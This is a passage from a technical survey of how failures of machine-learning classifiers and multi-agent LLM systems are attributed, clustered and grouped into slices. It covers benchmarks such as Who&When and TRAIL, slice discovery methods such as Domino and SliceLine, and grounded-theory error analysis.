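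The node's influence depends on the length of the message vectors as well as on w. If the message vectors have length 1 and w is 1, failures at different nodes are always at least 1.41 apart. Failures at the same node are closer than that whenever the angle between their message vectors is less than 90 degrees, so which failures are neighbours depends mostly on the node. Making the message vectors ten times as long has the same effect as setting w to 0.1, and which failures are neighbours then depends on the messages. Zhang and colleagues name OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the default embedding model in one place and BERT in another. The OpenAI model returns vectors of length 1, while BERT's are usually much longer unless someone rescales them.

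The paper compares three embedding models on the MATH problems. The resulting groupings were similar, with an adjusted Rand index of at least 0.87 (1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree about as much as chance would produce), and final accuracy stayed between 54.75% and 55.91%. This is somewhat reassuring about the choice of embedding model. But the comparison doesn't test w, and if the node determines most of the grouping, changing the message embedding would make little difference anyway.

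Zhang and colleagues leave a failure out of the clustering if the language model's diagnosis is unreadable or has low confidence, and treat the remaining diagnostic mistakes as noise. Random mistakes tend to average out, but if the model consistently blames the presentation node for the planner's errors, collecting more failures won't correct the counts. Zhang and colleagues report 98.5% accuracy at finding the faulty node in a simulated workflow that they expanded from 50 to 1,000 nodes, but they injected those failures themselves, and accuracy on natural failures is much lower.

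### How often programs blame the right step

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of diagnosing them with a language model: giving it the whole trace at once, giving it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the trace contained the mistake. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. An agent often acts several times in a run, so the model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The agent figure is the better guide to accuracy for a failure signature, which records only the node.

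Newer models have improved on exact-step accuracy, though unevenly. *ReCast* (2026) reports accuracies from about 11% to 32% for Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, using the step-by-step method on Who&When and TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark that includes more of what happened in each run.

Mulian and colleagues report that even strong models scored only about 11% on TRAIL. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used 143 TRAIL traces, which are about 32 steps long. GPT-4o came within two steps of the labelled error in 18% of them and never found the exact step. Always guessing the middle step scored 10% on information-retrieval tasks and 3% on coding tasks. None of these figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

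Some newer benchmarks avoid the labelling problem by inserting errors deliberately. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs with an injected error. The researchers know which step they changed, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in Who&When Pro that make the labels predictable, so a program could score well without diagnosing anything. The same audit found that in another benchmark, AFTraj, the ranking of the judging models depends on the mix of failures, so an accuracy figure for diagnosis can leave out as much as an error rate does.

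### How far annotators agree

The human labels behind these scores are uncertain too. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling Who&When, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they reached a consensus.

The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

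MAST, a widely used taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 failure modes in three categories. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces with high agreement (a kappa of 0.88). But with only 15 traces for 14 modes, some modes probably appeared at most once or twice. MAST labels also apply to whole traces, so the annotators didn't have to agree on which step failed.

Ma and colleagues object that many of these modes are symptoms rather than causes. From the most frequent one, step repetition, an engineer learns that the agent kept doing the same thing, but not why. Repetition is probably easier to agree on than its cause, which may be one reason for the high kappa. Agreement can be far lower for other judgements. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached only 0.398 on a version of kappa for larger groups when they judged "grounding", the first of four stages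 at which collaboration between agents can fail.

Using language models instead of people to attribute failures doesn't remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* tested three additional models as judges, and their attributions sometimes differed even with identical inputs and definitions.

### Diagnosing new failures from old ones

In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to improve attribution by reusing earlier diagnoses. They take failures that people have already labelled, cluster them by similarity, and have GPT-5 write one *error schema* for each cluster. A schema lists the typical signs of the error, the conditions that lead to it, and rules for detecting it. When a new run fails, the program gives a language model the run's trace and the schemas most similar to it. If a user confirms the model's diagnosis and no stored schema is close to the new failure, the program writes a new one.

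With schemas, GPT-5's exact-step accuracy on Who&When rose from 18.3% to 38.1% for automatically generated systems and from 8.6% to 17.2% for a hand-crafted one. The hand-crafted subset has only 58 failures, so the second gain is five more correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly benefited and did slightly worse on the generated systems. Yu and colleagues chose the number of schemas (one for the generated systems and ten for the hand-crafted one) using a smaller model's results on the same data, which may have inflated the reported accuracy.

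The condensed form of the schemas seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, complete earlier traces as examples instead of schemas, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.2% on the hand-crafted system but fell from 19.1% to 15.9% on the generated ones. With schemas, its accuracy was 12.1% on the hand-crafted system and 19.8% on the generated ones.

The method relies on failures recurring. Yu and colleagues report that over 80% of the failures in Who&When have a close match elsewhere in the dataset, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between BERT embeddings. This is weak evidence that matching failures share a cause, because unrelated texts often have similar BERT embeddings, and traces from similar systems share a lot of wording. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that old failures help diagnose new ones.

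Using schemas could also distort the failure distribution. A language model that has just read about agents trusting unverified web pages may find that mistake in a run that failed for another reason. This would inflate the counts of known failure modes and reduce those of new ones, so failures would look more concentrated than they are.

### Research papers and bug reports

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applies one taxonomy to 397 failures extracted from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Each record has fields for who or what was responsible, the type of failure (one of 65), the stage of the workflow, and the capability involved.

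The responsibility field separates failures that look the same to a user but need repairs in different places. A tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument, because the external service was down, or because the service sent a malformed reply that the agent didn't check.

| Share of recorded failures | Research papers | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External API or tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
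| Misuse of a tool by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| All failures during execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |

A team would work on planning before external tools if it set its priorities from the papers, but would do the reverse if it used GitHub. This difference between the sources is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for failures during execution is 46.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 39.1 to 53.6, after allowing for related records from the same paper or code repository).

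Li and colleagues warn that these figures reflect the failures visible in each source and can't establish how common those failures are in use. When a service is down, a programmer can paste the error message into a bug report. But a poor plan may only produce a mediocre answer, which resembles one of *MAESTRO*'s silent failures and may never be reported on GitHub.

The choice of taxonomy also affects how well a team can describe its failures. In Li and colleagues' mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. A team that used only MAST would have to put most of these failures in modes that fit poorly or leave them out.

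A failure mode's share of the records depends on how often it occurs and how likely someone is to record it. Suppose 100 runs crash and another 100 quietly return a wrong answer, and users report 40 of the crashes and five of the wrong answers. Crashes then make up 89% of the bug reports but only half of the failures. Anyone who knew both reporting rates could correct for them, but no one can tell from bug reports alone how many failures went unreported. A team can avoid this bias by logging every run of its own system and applying the same test to all of them, though it still has to decide which node caused each failure.

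## Finding groups of inputs on which a model does badly

Slice discovery starts from a whole labelled test set, including the cases the model gets right, because failures alone are not enough to calculate an error rate. A program then searches for slices (groups of inputs) with a high error rate, without anyone specifying them beforehand. Most of this research concerns classifiers of tables, images or text rather than agents.

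### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal statement of the problem. Each example has an input x, a true label y and a hidden list of memberships S₁, …, Sₖ, where Sⱼ is 1 if the example belongs to slice j. Slices may overlap. A classifier underperforms on slice j if

accuracy(Sⱼ = 1) < accuracy(Sⱼ = 0) − ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the application (10 percentage points in their own tests). Given the classifier and a set of labelled examples, a slice discovery method has to return *slicing functions* ψ₁, ψ₂, and so on. Each takes an input with its label and returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everything else. The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice u, there is a slicing function v with

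P(Sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ(x, y) = 1) > β

More than a share β of the group must belong to the slice. This condition does not measure how much of the slice the method finds. If a classifier does badly on 200 night-time photos and the method returns only ten photos, all from those 200, the method has succeeded. Ten photos may be enough for an engineer to recognise the weakness, but they don't show how large it is.

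This definition includes coherence only by assuming that the hidden slices match concepts a domain expert would know. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) makes coherence part of the goal. The group should be as coherent as possible, and its average loss must exceed the average for *all* examples by ε. This test is stricter than comparing the group with the rest. For example, System A's date slice had an error rate of 34%, which is 30 points above the rate for the other tasks but only 24 points above the overall rate. The gap from the overall rate always equals the gap from the rest multiplied by the share of examples outside the slice, so the difference matters most for large slices.

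### Searching the columns of a table

When data is in a table, a program can define slices by column values. *Slice Finder*, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, uses combinations of these values, such as country = Germany and sex = male. Such slices are automatically coherent, because the definition of each slice is also its description.

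The main example is a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The measure of error is log loss, which is close to 0 for confident correct answers, 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess, and higher for confident mistakes. The average loss was 0.35 for all 30,000 people, 0.41 for the 20,000 men, 0.22 for the 10,000 women, and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates.

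Slice Finder applies two tests to each candidate. Welch's t-test checks whether the gap between the slice and the rest could easily be due to chance. The *effect size* compares the gap with how much individual losses vary:

φ = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(σ²ᵢₙ + σ²ₒᵤₜ)

Here σ² is the variance of the losses. The effect size was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates. For system A's date slice, the effect size is 0.83, counting a failure as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0. That is large by the usual rule of thumb. The t-statistic is 8.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

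The search starts with single column values and reports any that pass both tests. It then adds a second condition to the slices that did not pass, tests those combinations, and keeps adding conditions in this way until it has as many slices as the user asked for. Because so many tests would produce false alarms (eight tests at the 5% level give a 34% chance of at least one), Slice Finder uses α-investing. Each test uses up part of an initial allowance for false alarms, and each discovery adds to the allowance, so the number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance.

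Slice Finder never subdivides a slice it has already reported. If it reports "male", it won't examine "male with a doctorate". This keeps the list short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that it can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their own program gives every combination a score instead:

score = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

where ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average overall, n is the number of examples and |S| is the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices.

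At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting and use in their pseudocode, no slice can score above zero, so SliceLine returns nothing because it returns only slices with positive scores. For example, a slice with a fifth of the examples can have an error rate at most five times the average, which happens when it contains every error. Both brackets then equal 4 and cancel. System A's date slice scores −0.8 with α = 0.5 and 2.08 with α = 0.95, the default in their experiments, so 0.95 is the better starting value.

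SliceLine finds the exact top slices without scoring every combination. Adding a condition can only remove examples, so a combination never has more examples, or a larger total error, than any of the slices it came from. The program uses these limits to calculate the best score a combination could reach. If that score is too low, it skips the combination and every other one that adds conditions to it. On a census table with 32,561 rows and 14 columns, SliceLine took at most 68 seconds, while Slice Finder's reported time was over 100 seconds. Tables with strongly correlated columns are harder, and on two of them Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at combinations of three or four conditions. They don't correct for the number of tests, relying instead on a minimum slice size (by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger) and on someone inspecting the results.

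### Making columns for images and text

A photograph is stored as pixels, with no column for a property such as "taken at night", and nobody can act on a finding that a model fails when one particular pixel is dark. One solution is to create the columns. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to image metadata, so that a slice can be defined as, for example, men who are at least 90% hidden behind something. *HiBug2* (2025) builds slices from tags and discards any combination with too few matching images. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a program in which the user writes a criterion in ordinary language and a language model marks which examples meet it.

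These methods return slices that are easy to understand, but they can find a weakness only if a person or a model has suggested the relevant property. The alternative is to group the examples by their embeddings first and then work out what the members of each group have in common.

Ordinary clustering isn't enough to find these groups, because similar examples are not necessarily ones on which the model fails. When Chung and colleagues ran k-means on their tables as a comparison, it returned large clusters with effect sizes around zero. The program also needs some information about the errors.

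### How Domino works

Researchers still compare newer methods with Domino, which is now four years old. It first gives every image an embedding from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP gives a photo and a sentence describing it similar embeddings. It is likely to do poorly on X-rays and can't take brain recordings as input, so for those Eyuboglu and colleagues used networks trained on scans or recordings paired with doctors' reports.

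Next, Domino fits a mixture model. Simply adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate often failed in their tests, probably because the other coordinates drowned it out. Instead, every slice j gets its own distribution of true labels and its own distribution of predictions, besides the usual Gaussian cloud. The program maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ × N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

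where πⱼ is the weight of slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The last two factors are largest when nearly all members of a slice have the same label and the same prediction, for example "no bird" and "bird". The exponent γ sets how much these two factors count compared with the embedding. With γ = 0, the model is an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors altogether.

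A toy example with 200 photos, none containing a bird, shows what γ does. 100 photos show open sky and 100 show rooms. A poor classifier reports a bird in 70 of the sky photos and 30 of the room photos. The embedding has one coordinate, and the photos of each scene form a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two clouds are 3 apart. The program can sort the photos into two slices by scene or by whether the classifier was right.

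| Sorting | Error rates of the two slices | Photos in each slice | Spread of the embedding | Log-likelihood per photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By scene | 70% and 30% | 100 of one scene | 1 | −0.61γ |
| By verdict | 100% and 0% | 70 of one scene, 30 of the other | 1.7 | −0.53 |

The last column leaves out the terms that are the same for both. If the program sorts by scene, each slice contains a mixture of right and wrong predictions, which costs 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 per photo, multiplied by γ. If it sorts by verdict, the predictions are uniform but each cloud has to stretch over both scenes, which costs ln 1.7 = 0.53. Sorting by scene therefore fits better when γ is below 0.87, and sorting by verdict fits better above that. A low γ produces slices that a person can name but that contain many correct predictions. A high γ produces a slice with nothing but errors and no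 single scene. (The calculation assigns each photo wholly to one slice, whereas Domino can divide it.)

The break-even value of γ depends on the number of coordinates in the embedding. If ten independent coordinates separated the scenes this well, it would be 8.7. Domino usually uses 128 coordinates, which may be why its default γ is as high as 10. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the model doesn't underperform on them.

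Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of labels. With that many slices, it can also isolate the 70 sky photos in which the classifier wrongly detected a bird. This slice is coherent and has an error rate of 100%, but only because Domino used the classifier's predictions to help assign photos to it. It is in effect another cluster of failures. To learn that the classifier fails on 70% of sky photos, an engineer has to find the other 30, which Domino has put in a different slice.

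The rule for choosing which slices to return can miss a slice whose errors cancel out. Suppose a slice contains 50 photos in which the classifier missed a bird and 50 in which it reported one that wasn't there. Half the labels are "bird" and so are half the predictions, so the two distributions match even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such mixtures unlikely by starting each slice from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predicted ones. In some of the Domino paper's tests, where the classifier had learned to rely on a correlated feature, the confusion matrix alone did better than Domino.

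Finally, Domino gives each slice a name. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Suppose the sky slice averages (0.8, 0.7) and all photos without birds average (0.8, 0.3), while the phrase "an empty scene" lies at (1, 0) and "sky" at (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "an empty scene" scores 0.8 and "sky" scores 0.7. Afterwards the slice is at (0, 0.4), so "an empty scene" scores 0 and "sky" scores 0.4. Someone has to prepare the list of phrases, such as the 10,000 most common words on Wikipedia. Domino always picks a phrase from the list, even if the slice has no common theme or the right word isn't there.

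### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Domino divides up the whole embedding space, including the parts where the classifier does well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search only for regions of high loss. They use the embedding from the classifier's own last hidden layer and give example i the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

An example's weight is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 some distance away, at a rate that τ controls. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above S. Without this minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst example. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the examples already covered and searches again.

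On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish. The sentiment classifier had learned from English and consistently labelled them negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint with a four-star rating. An engineer who read only those reviews would have learned about the bad labels and missed the problem with Spanish.

The minimum size is also the method's main weakness, because someone has to choose it without knowing how large the bad groups are. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. For a set of 50,000 images, the minimum would be 1,000. If the classifier gets all 100 images in a group wrong, and 20% of the images around them, a region of 1,000 containing the group would have an error rate of only about 28%, and only one in ten of its images would belong to the group. Spotlight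 also uses only the loss, so it can't separate false alarms from misses. d'Eon and colleagues describe their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering test as more ambiguous.

PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, projects the embeddings onto two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as another coordinate, and clusters the points. With so few coordinates, the confidence is much more likely to affect the clusters than a loss value attached to a long embedding. However, reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can put unrelated examples side by side. PlaneSpot also needs predicted probabilities, which limits it to classification. It did worst of four methods when Yu, Zou and colleagues compared it with Spotlight, Domino and their own program.

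### Errors with the same training influences

Two photos can look alike to CLIP and still fail for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023), a slice is coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and the reason is the effect of the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if one removed a training example z′ and trained the model again:

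I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Each test example has one influence value for every training example, possibly millions in all. InfEmbed compresses these values into a short vector for each example, so that the dot product of two vectors approximates the influence. It then runs k-means on the test examples' vectors.

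If only the last layer of the network counts, two test examples are similar when the following product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the last-layer embedding, p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. Take three photos with the same embedding. In two of them, the classifier is 90% sure of a bird that isn't there, so y − p is (−0.9, 0.9) for both and the first factor is 1.62. In the third, it is 90% sure that there is no bird when there is one. There y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the factor is −1.62. False alarms therefore group with false alarms and misses with misses, as in Domino, but without a γ to tune.

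In another version of InfEmbed, the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size for the slices instead of choosing the number of clusters. The program then keeps splitting clusters until it finds some that qualify or the pieces become too small.

The method requires the training data and the model's gradients, so someone with only API access to a model can't use it, whereas Domino needs only predictions. The method also explains errors only through examples that are in the training set. If a hospital's classifier fails on children because the training set had no scans of children, the influence scores can identify the adult scans that contributed to the errors, but not the scans that were missing.

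### Compact groups on a manifold

MCSD, the method of Yu, Zou and colleagues, includes coherence directly in the quantity it maximises. It assumes that embeddings tend to lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Two points on neighbouring folds of a crumpled sheet of paper are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. MCSD approximates distance along the surface with a graph that links each example to its nearest neighbours. The *manifold compactness* of a group is the average number of links from a member to other members.

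The program gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on example i and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the data. Because the formula uses only losses, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as finding objects in images.

Like Domino's γ, λ sets the balance between errors and coherence. Suppose one group of ten photos contains ten errors and 20 links, and another contains seven errors and 60 links. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the groups score 10 + 20λ and 7 + 60λ, so the second scores higher once λ exceeds 0.075. The formula does not enforce the threshold ε from Yu, Zou and colleagues' definition, so with λ high enough, MCSD could return a dense group that the model handles well. The user should therefore check the group's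 error rate.

The tests measured *precision@10*, the share of a group's ten strongest members that belong to a known slice. On slices that were rare in training, MCSD scored 61.1%, compared with 52.5% for Domino, 28.7% for Spotlight and 18.1% for PlaneSpot. MCSD also scored highest on manifold compactness, but that is less impressive because it is the only one of the four methods designed to maximise that measure.

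### Asking a person which errors belong together

The methods so far involve people only at the end. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) bring an annotator into the search. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The model may be confusing "colder" with "further north". A program could look for a similar case, such as whether one goes north or south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris (GPT-5 wrongly answered south), and the annotator would judge whether both errors follow the same pattern. Each judgment helps train a small classifier to recognize which errors belong to the slice, and the program uses that classifier to choose the next case for the annotator.

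Their experiments test only part of this idea. The data were online comments labeled for toxicity and other properties, such as whether a comment mentions women or drew a "disagree" reaction. The program had to learn to identify one of these existing groups from embeddings produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It worked best when it requested labels for the comments it was least certain about. On the "disagree" group, it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504.

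That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the group is. If 15% of the comments belonged to it, answering "no" every time would be right 85% of the time, and Zhang, Wald and colleagues give no such baseline. They also report the highest test accuracy across their configurations, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The method does save labels, since choosing comments at random did worse, but the saving varied a lot between groups. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which probably share obvious words. For the "disagree" and "sad" groups, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels in some configurations.

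People defined the groups in advance, and the paper's formal problem doesn't require the model to do badly on them. The experiments show that a program can learn to recognise a group from a few examples, but an engineer would still have to notice the first errors and suspect a pattern.

### Proposing descriptions and then testing them

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of Domino's steps, writing the descriptions first. It applies to object detectors, which draw a box around each car or bicycle in an image. These detectors' failures often depend on how objects relate, as in "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A list of separate tags expresses such relations badly.

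A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, based partly on general knowledge and partly on image captions. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then scores how well each object fits each condition. The score c ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". Correct detections are scored as well as errors, so an error rate can be calculated for each condition.

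To decide which conditions to keep, the program takes all objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by score, and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line of error against score in each window and keeps the condition if the steepest slope is above 0.2. Dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test, but "very distant cars" failed because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

This test seems easy to pass by luck, since a window may contain as few as five objects. Suppose their scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails on two of them. If it fails on the two with the highest scores, the slope is 30, and even if the failures fall at random, the slope exceeds 0.2 four times out of ten. Taking the steepest of many windows makes a lucky pass even more likely. A rank correlation with a significance test, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried, looks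 safer. It did about equally well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77) and stayed stable after a correction for multiple tests.

The GH-ESD team built its own benchmark, in which researchers defined 21 slices for object detection and annotators checked every relevant object. GH-ESD had a precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2*, the best earlier method. When both methods used the same language model, the gap was only 0.01 for the top five members but 0.14 for the top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations relevant to a real slice, compared with 74% of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions. The same model had written GH-ESD's descriptions, so this comparison may favour them.

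Most of the improvement seems to come from the descriptions. Replacing a plain error-rate threshold with the trend test raised the F1 score by 3.7% on average. Descriptions from general knowledge alone gave a precision@10 of 0.62, those from captions alone gave 0.21, and the two together gave 0.73.

Real test sets will be harder than this benchmark, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 21 slices with the correct answer. A detector in use makes many unrelated mistakes, and some will match a description by coincidence. As the paper acknowledges, the method can't confirm a failure that is too rare in the test images, and it isn't guaranteed to propose every description that matters.

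### Clustering errors by named concepts

The name that CLIP or a language model gives a slice may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its decision. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A person can change one concept and see how the predicted class changes.

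CB-SLICE uses only the examples the model got wrong. It measures how much changing each concept would alter the predicted class and keeps the most influential concepts. It then fits a mixture model to the concept predictions, with extra terms that favour slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. It explains a slice by listing the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move examples out of it.

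The explanations can be specific enough to suggest where to make a repair. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In another slice, the model read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Most pairs of ones in the training data were red, but the pairs in this slice were not. The first fault lies in the part of the model that recognises concepts, and the second in the part that combines them.

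With concept and class predictors trained together, CB-SLICE had a precision@10 of 0.83 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with misleading backgrounds, against 0.62 for Domino, the next best. On photos of cats and dogs, it was 0.91 against 0.86. These comparisons favour CB-SLICE because it clusters only errors, and the known slices probably make up a larger share of the errors than of the whole test set. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the advantage. The comparisons also favour CB-SLICE because its list of concepts included the attributes that define the known slices, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so it never had to find a property that nobody had named.

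Scores for the same method can also differ widely between papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues drew a new validation set from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare, and this probably explains part of the difference.

CB-SLICE depends on concept labels that are accurate and cover whatever causes the failures. Waterbirds has 112 labels for parts of birds, but few companies have anything similar for their own data. A team with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, possibly on top of the existing network, and the new model may not make the same mistakes as the classifier.

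CB-SLICE groups only a model's errors, so its slices have no error rates. The model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain why it misclassified the rest. In one slice of these errors, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that belongs to water birds in about 94% of cases. Measuring how often that combination leads to a mistake requires the full test set.

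## Grouping written error descriptions into failure modes

Slice discovery mostly groups inputs, but a model can fail on similar inputs for different reasons. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an algebra question that asked for the positive integers satisfying a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found (10, 10, 1) and its two reorderings, but gave only one of the three as its final answer. A slice of algebra questions would group this failure with those of models that never found a solution. An instruction to list every solution might prevent this failure, but more training in algebra probably wouldn't.

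Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProbeLLM* that embeddings of the questions alone also cluster by topic and mix different kinds of error. Their program therefore has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the right one, then embeds the question and the description together.

A written description of an error still partly reflects the task's topic, because a note about a failed spatial puzzle will contain words about space. For *The Collaboration Tax*, researchers turned 700 free-text descriptions of failed conversations between agents into vectors of word frequencies and grouped them with k-means. In each of the 16 resulting clusters, most descriptions came from one of three families of tasks. The researchers had picked 16 because it was the smallest number of clusters that produced this pattern, so the result partly reflects that choice.

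### Reading traces and taking notes

The old routine of sorting errors by hand now has a stricter form, borrowed from grounded theory, a method sociologists developed in the 1960s to build categories from interviews and field notes. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a version for developers of AI applications. Someone who knows the subject reads each trace and notes the first thing that went wrong (*open coding*), then merges similar notes into named categories (*axial coding*) before counting. For system A, "booked the hotel for March, client said April" and "invoice due date a month early" might both go under "day and month swapped".

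*Error analysis*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, adds two useful steps. After settling the categories, the reader goes back and labels every trace in the sample, including those read before a category existed. The reader also splits any category that combines two root causes.

Husain and Shankar recommend annotating at least 30 traces by hand before looking at suggestions from an AI agent, and working from a pool of about 100. The reader stops at *saturation*, when new traces no longer add or change a category. If a failure mode occurs in a share p of all traces, a random sample of n traces misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of missing a mode that occurs in 3% of traces is 40% with 30 traces and 5% with 100. For a mode in 1% of traces, it is still 37% with 100, so a reader who has reached saturation can easily miss a rare but serious failure.

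To find rare modes sooner, Husain and Shankar let the agent choose a varied first sample and then search for more examples of the failures already described. Targeted searches distort the counts, so a team that wants to measure each mode's share should apply the finished categories to a separate random sample.

Noting only the first failure saves time, but agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. An agent might open the wrong file, notice, open the right one and then misread a figure in it. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) recorded the step, a short description and a reason for every failure they saw, then marked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. In the example above, that would be the misread figure.

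Grouping error descriptions is slow. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one research team spent 328 person-hours sorting 687 errors in code written by language models, or almost half an hour per error. There is also little direct evidence that the procedure helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it because other people can check each step, but acknowledges that no controlled result shows it improves an agent system. The advice to start with a hundred traces is also an untested convention.

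### Handing the notes to language models

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a program that automates the whole procedure. One language model reads a trace and writes codes of two to five words, each with the steps it refers to and a quotation as evidence. A second groups the codes from a batch of traces into categories. A third compares these with the running list and adds, merges or splits categories. The program stops when the third model has added fewer than a set number of categories in two consecutive rounds. However, the third model's instructions favour merging wherever a match exists, so additions may slow down while the traces still contain new failures.

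On three benchmarks, AutoTraceGT's categories covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had defined. Agreement with the experts' explanations of individual failures varied more, from 58% on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, to 88% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A language model judged the matches. AutoTraceGT also found failures that fit none of the experts' categories, such as an agent on GAIA announcing a change of plan and then not carrying it out.

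AutoTraceGT uses successful traces as well as failed ones, which helps rule out false leads. In a set of web-browsing runs, clicking a visible button was associated with success, while clicking and then declaring the task finished without checking was associated with failure. Someone who read only the failed runs would have seen a lot of clicking and might have blamed it.

### How ErrorMap works

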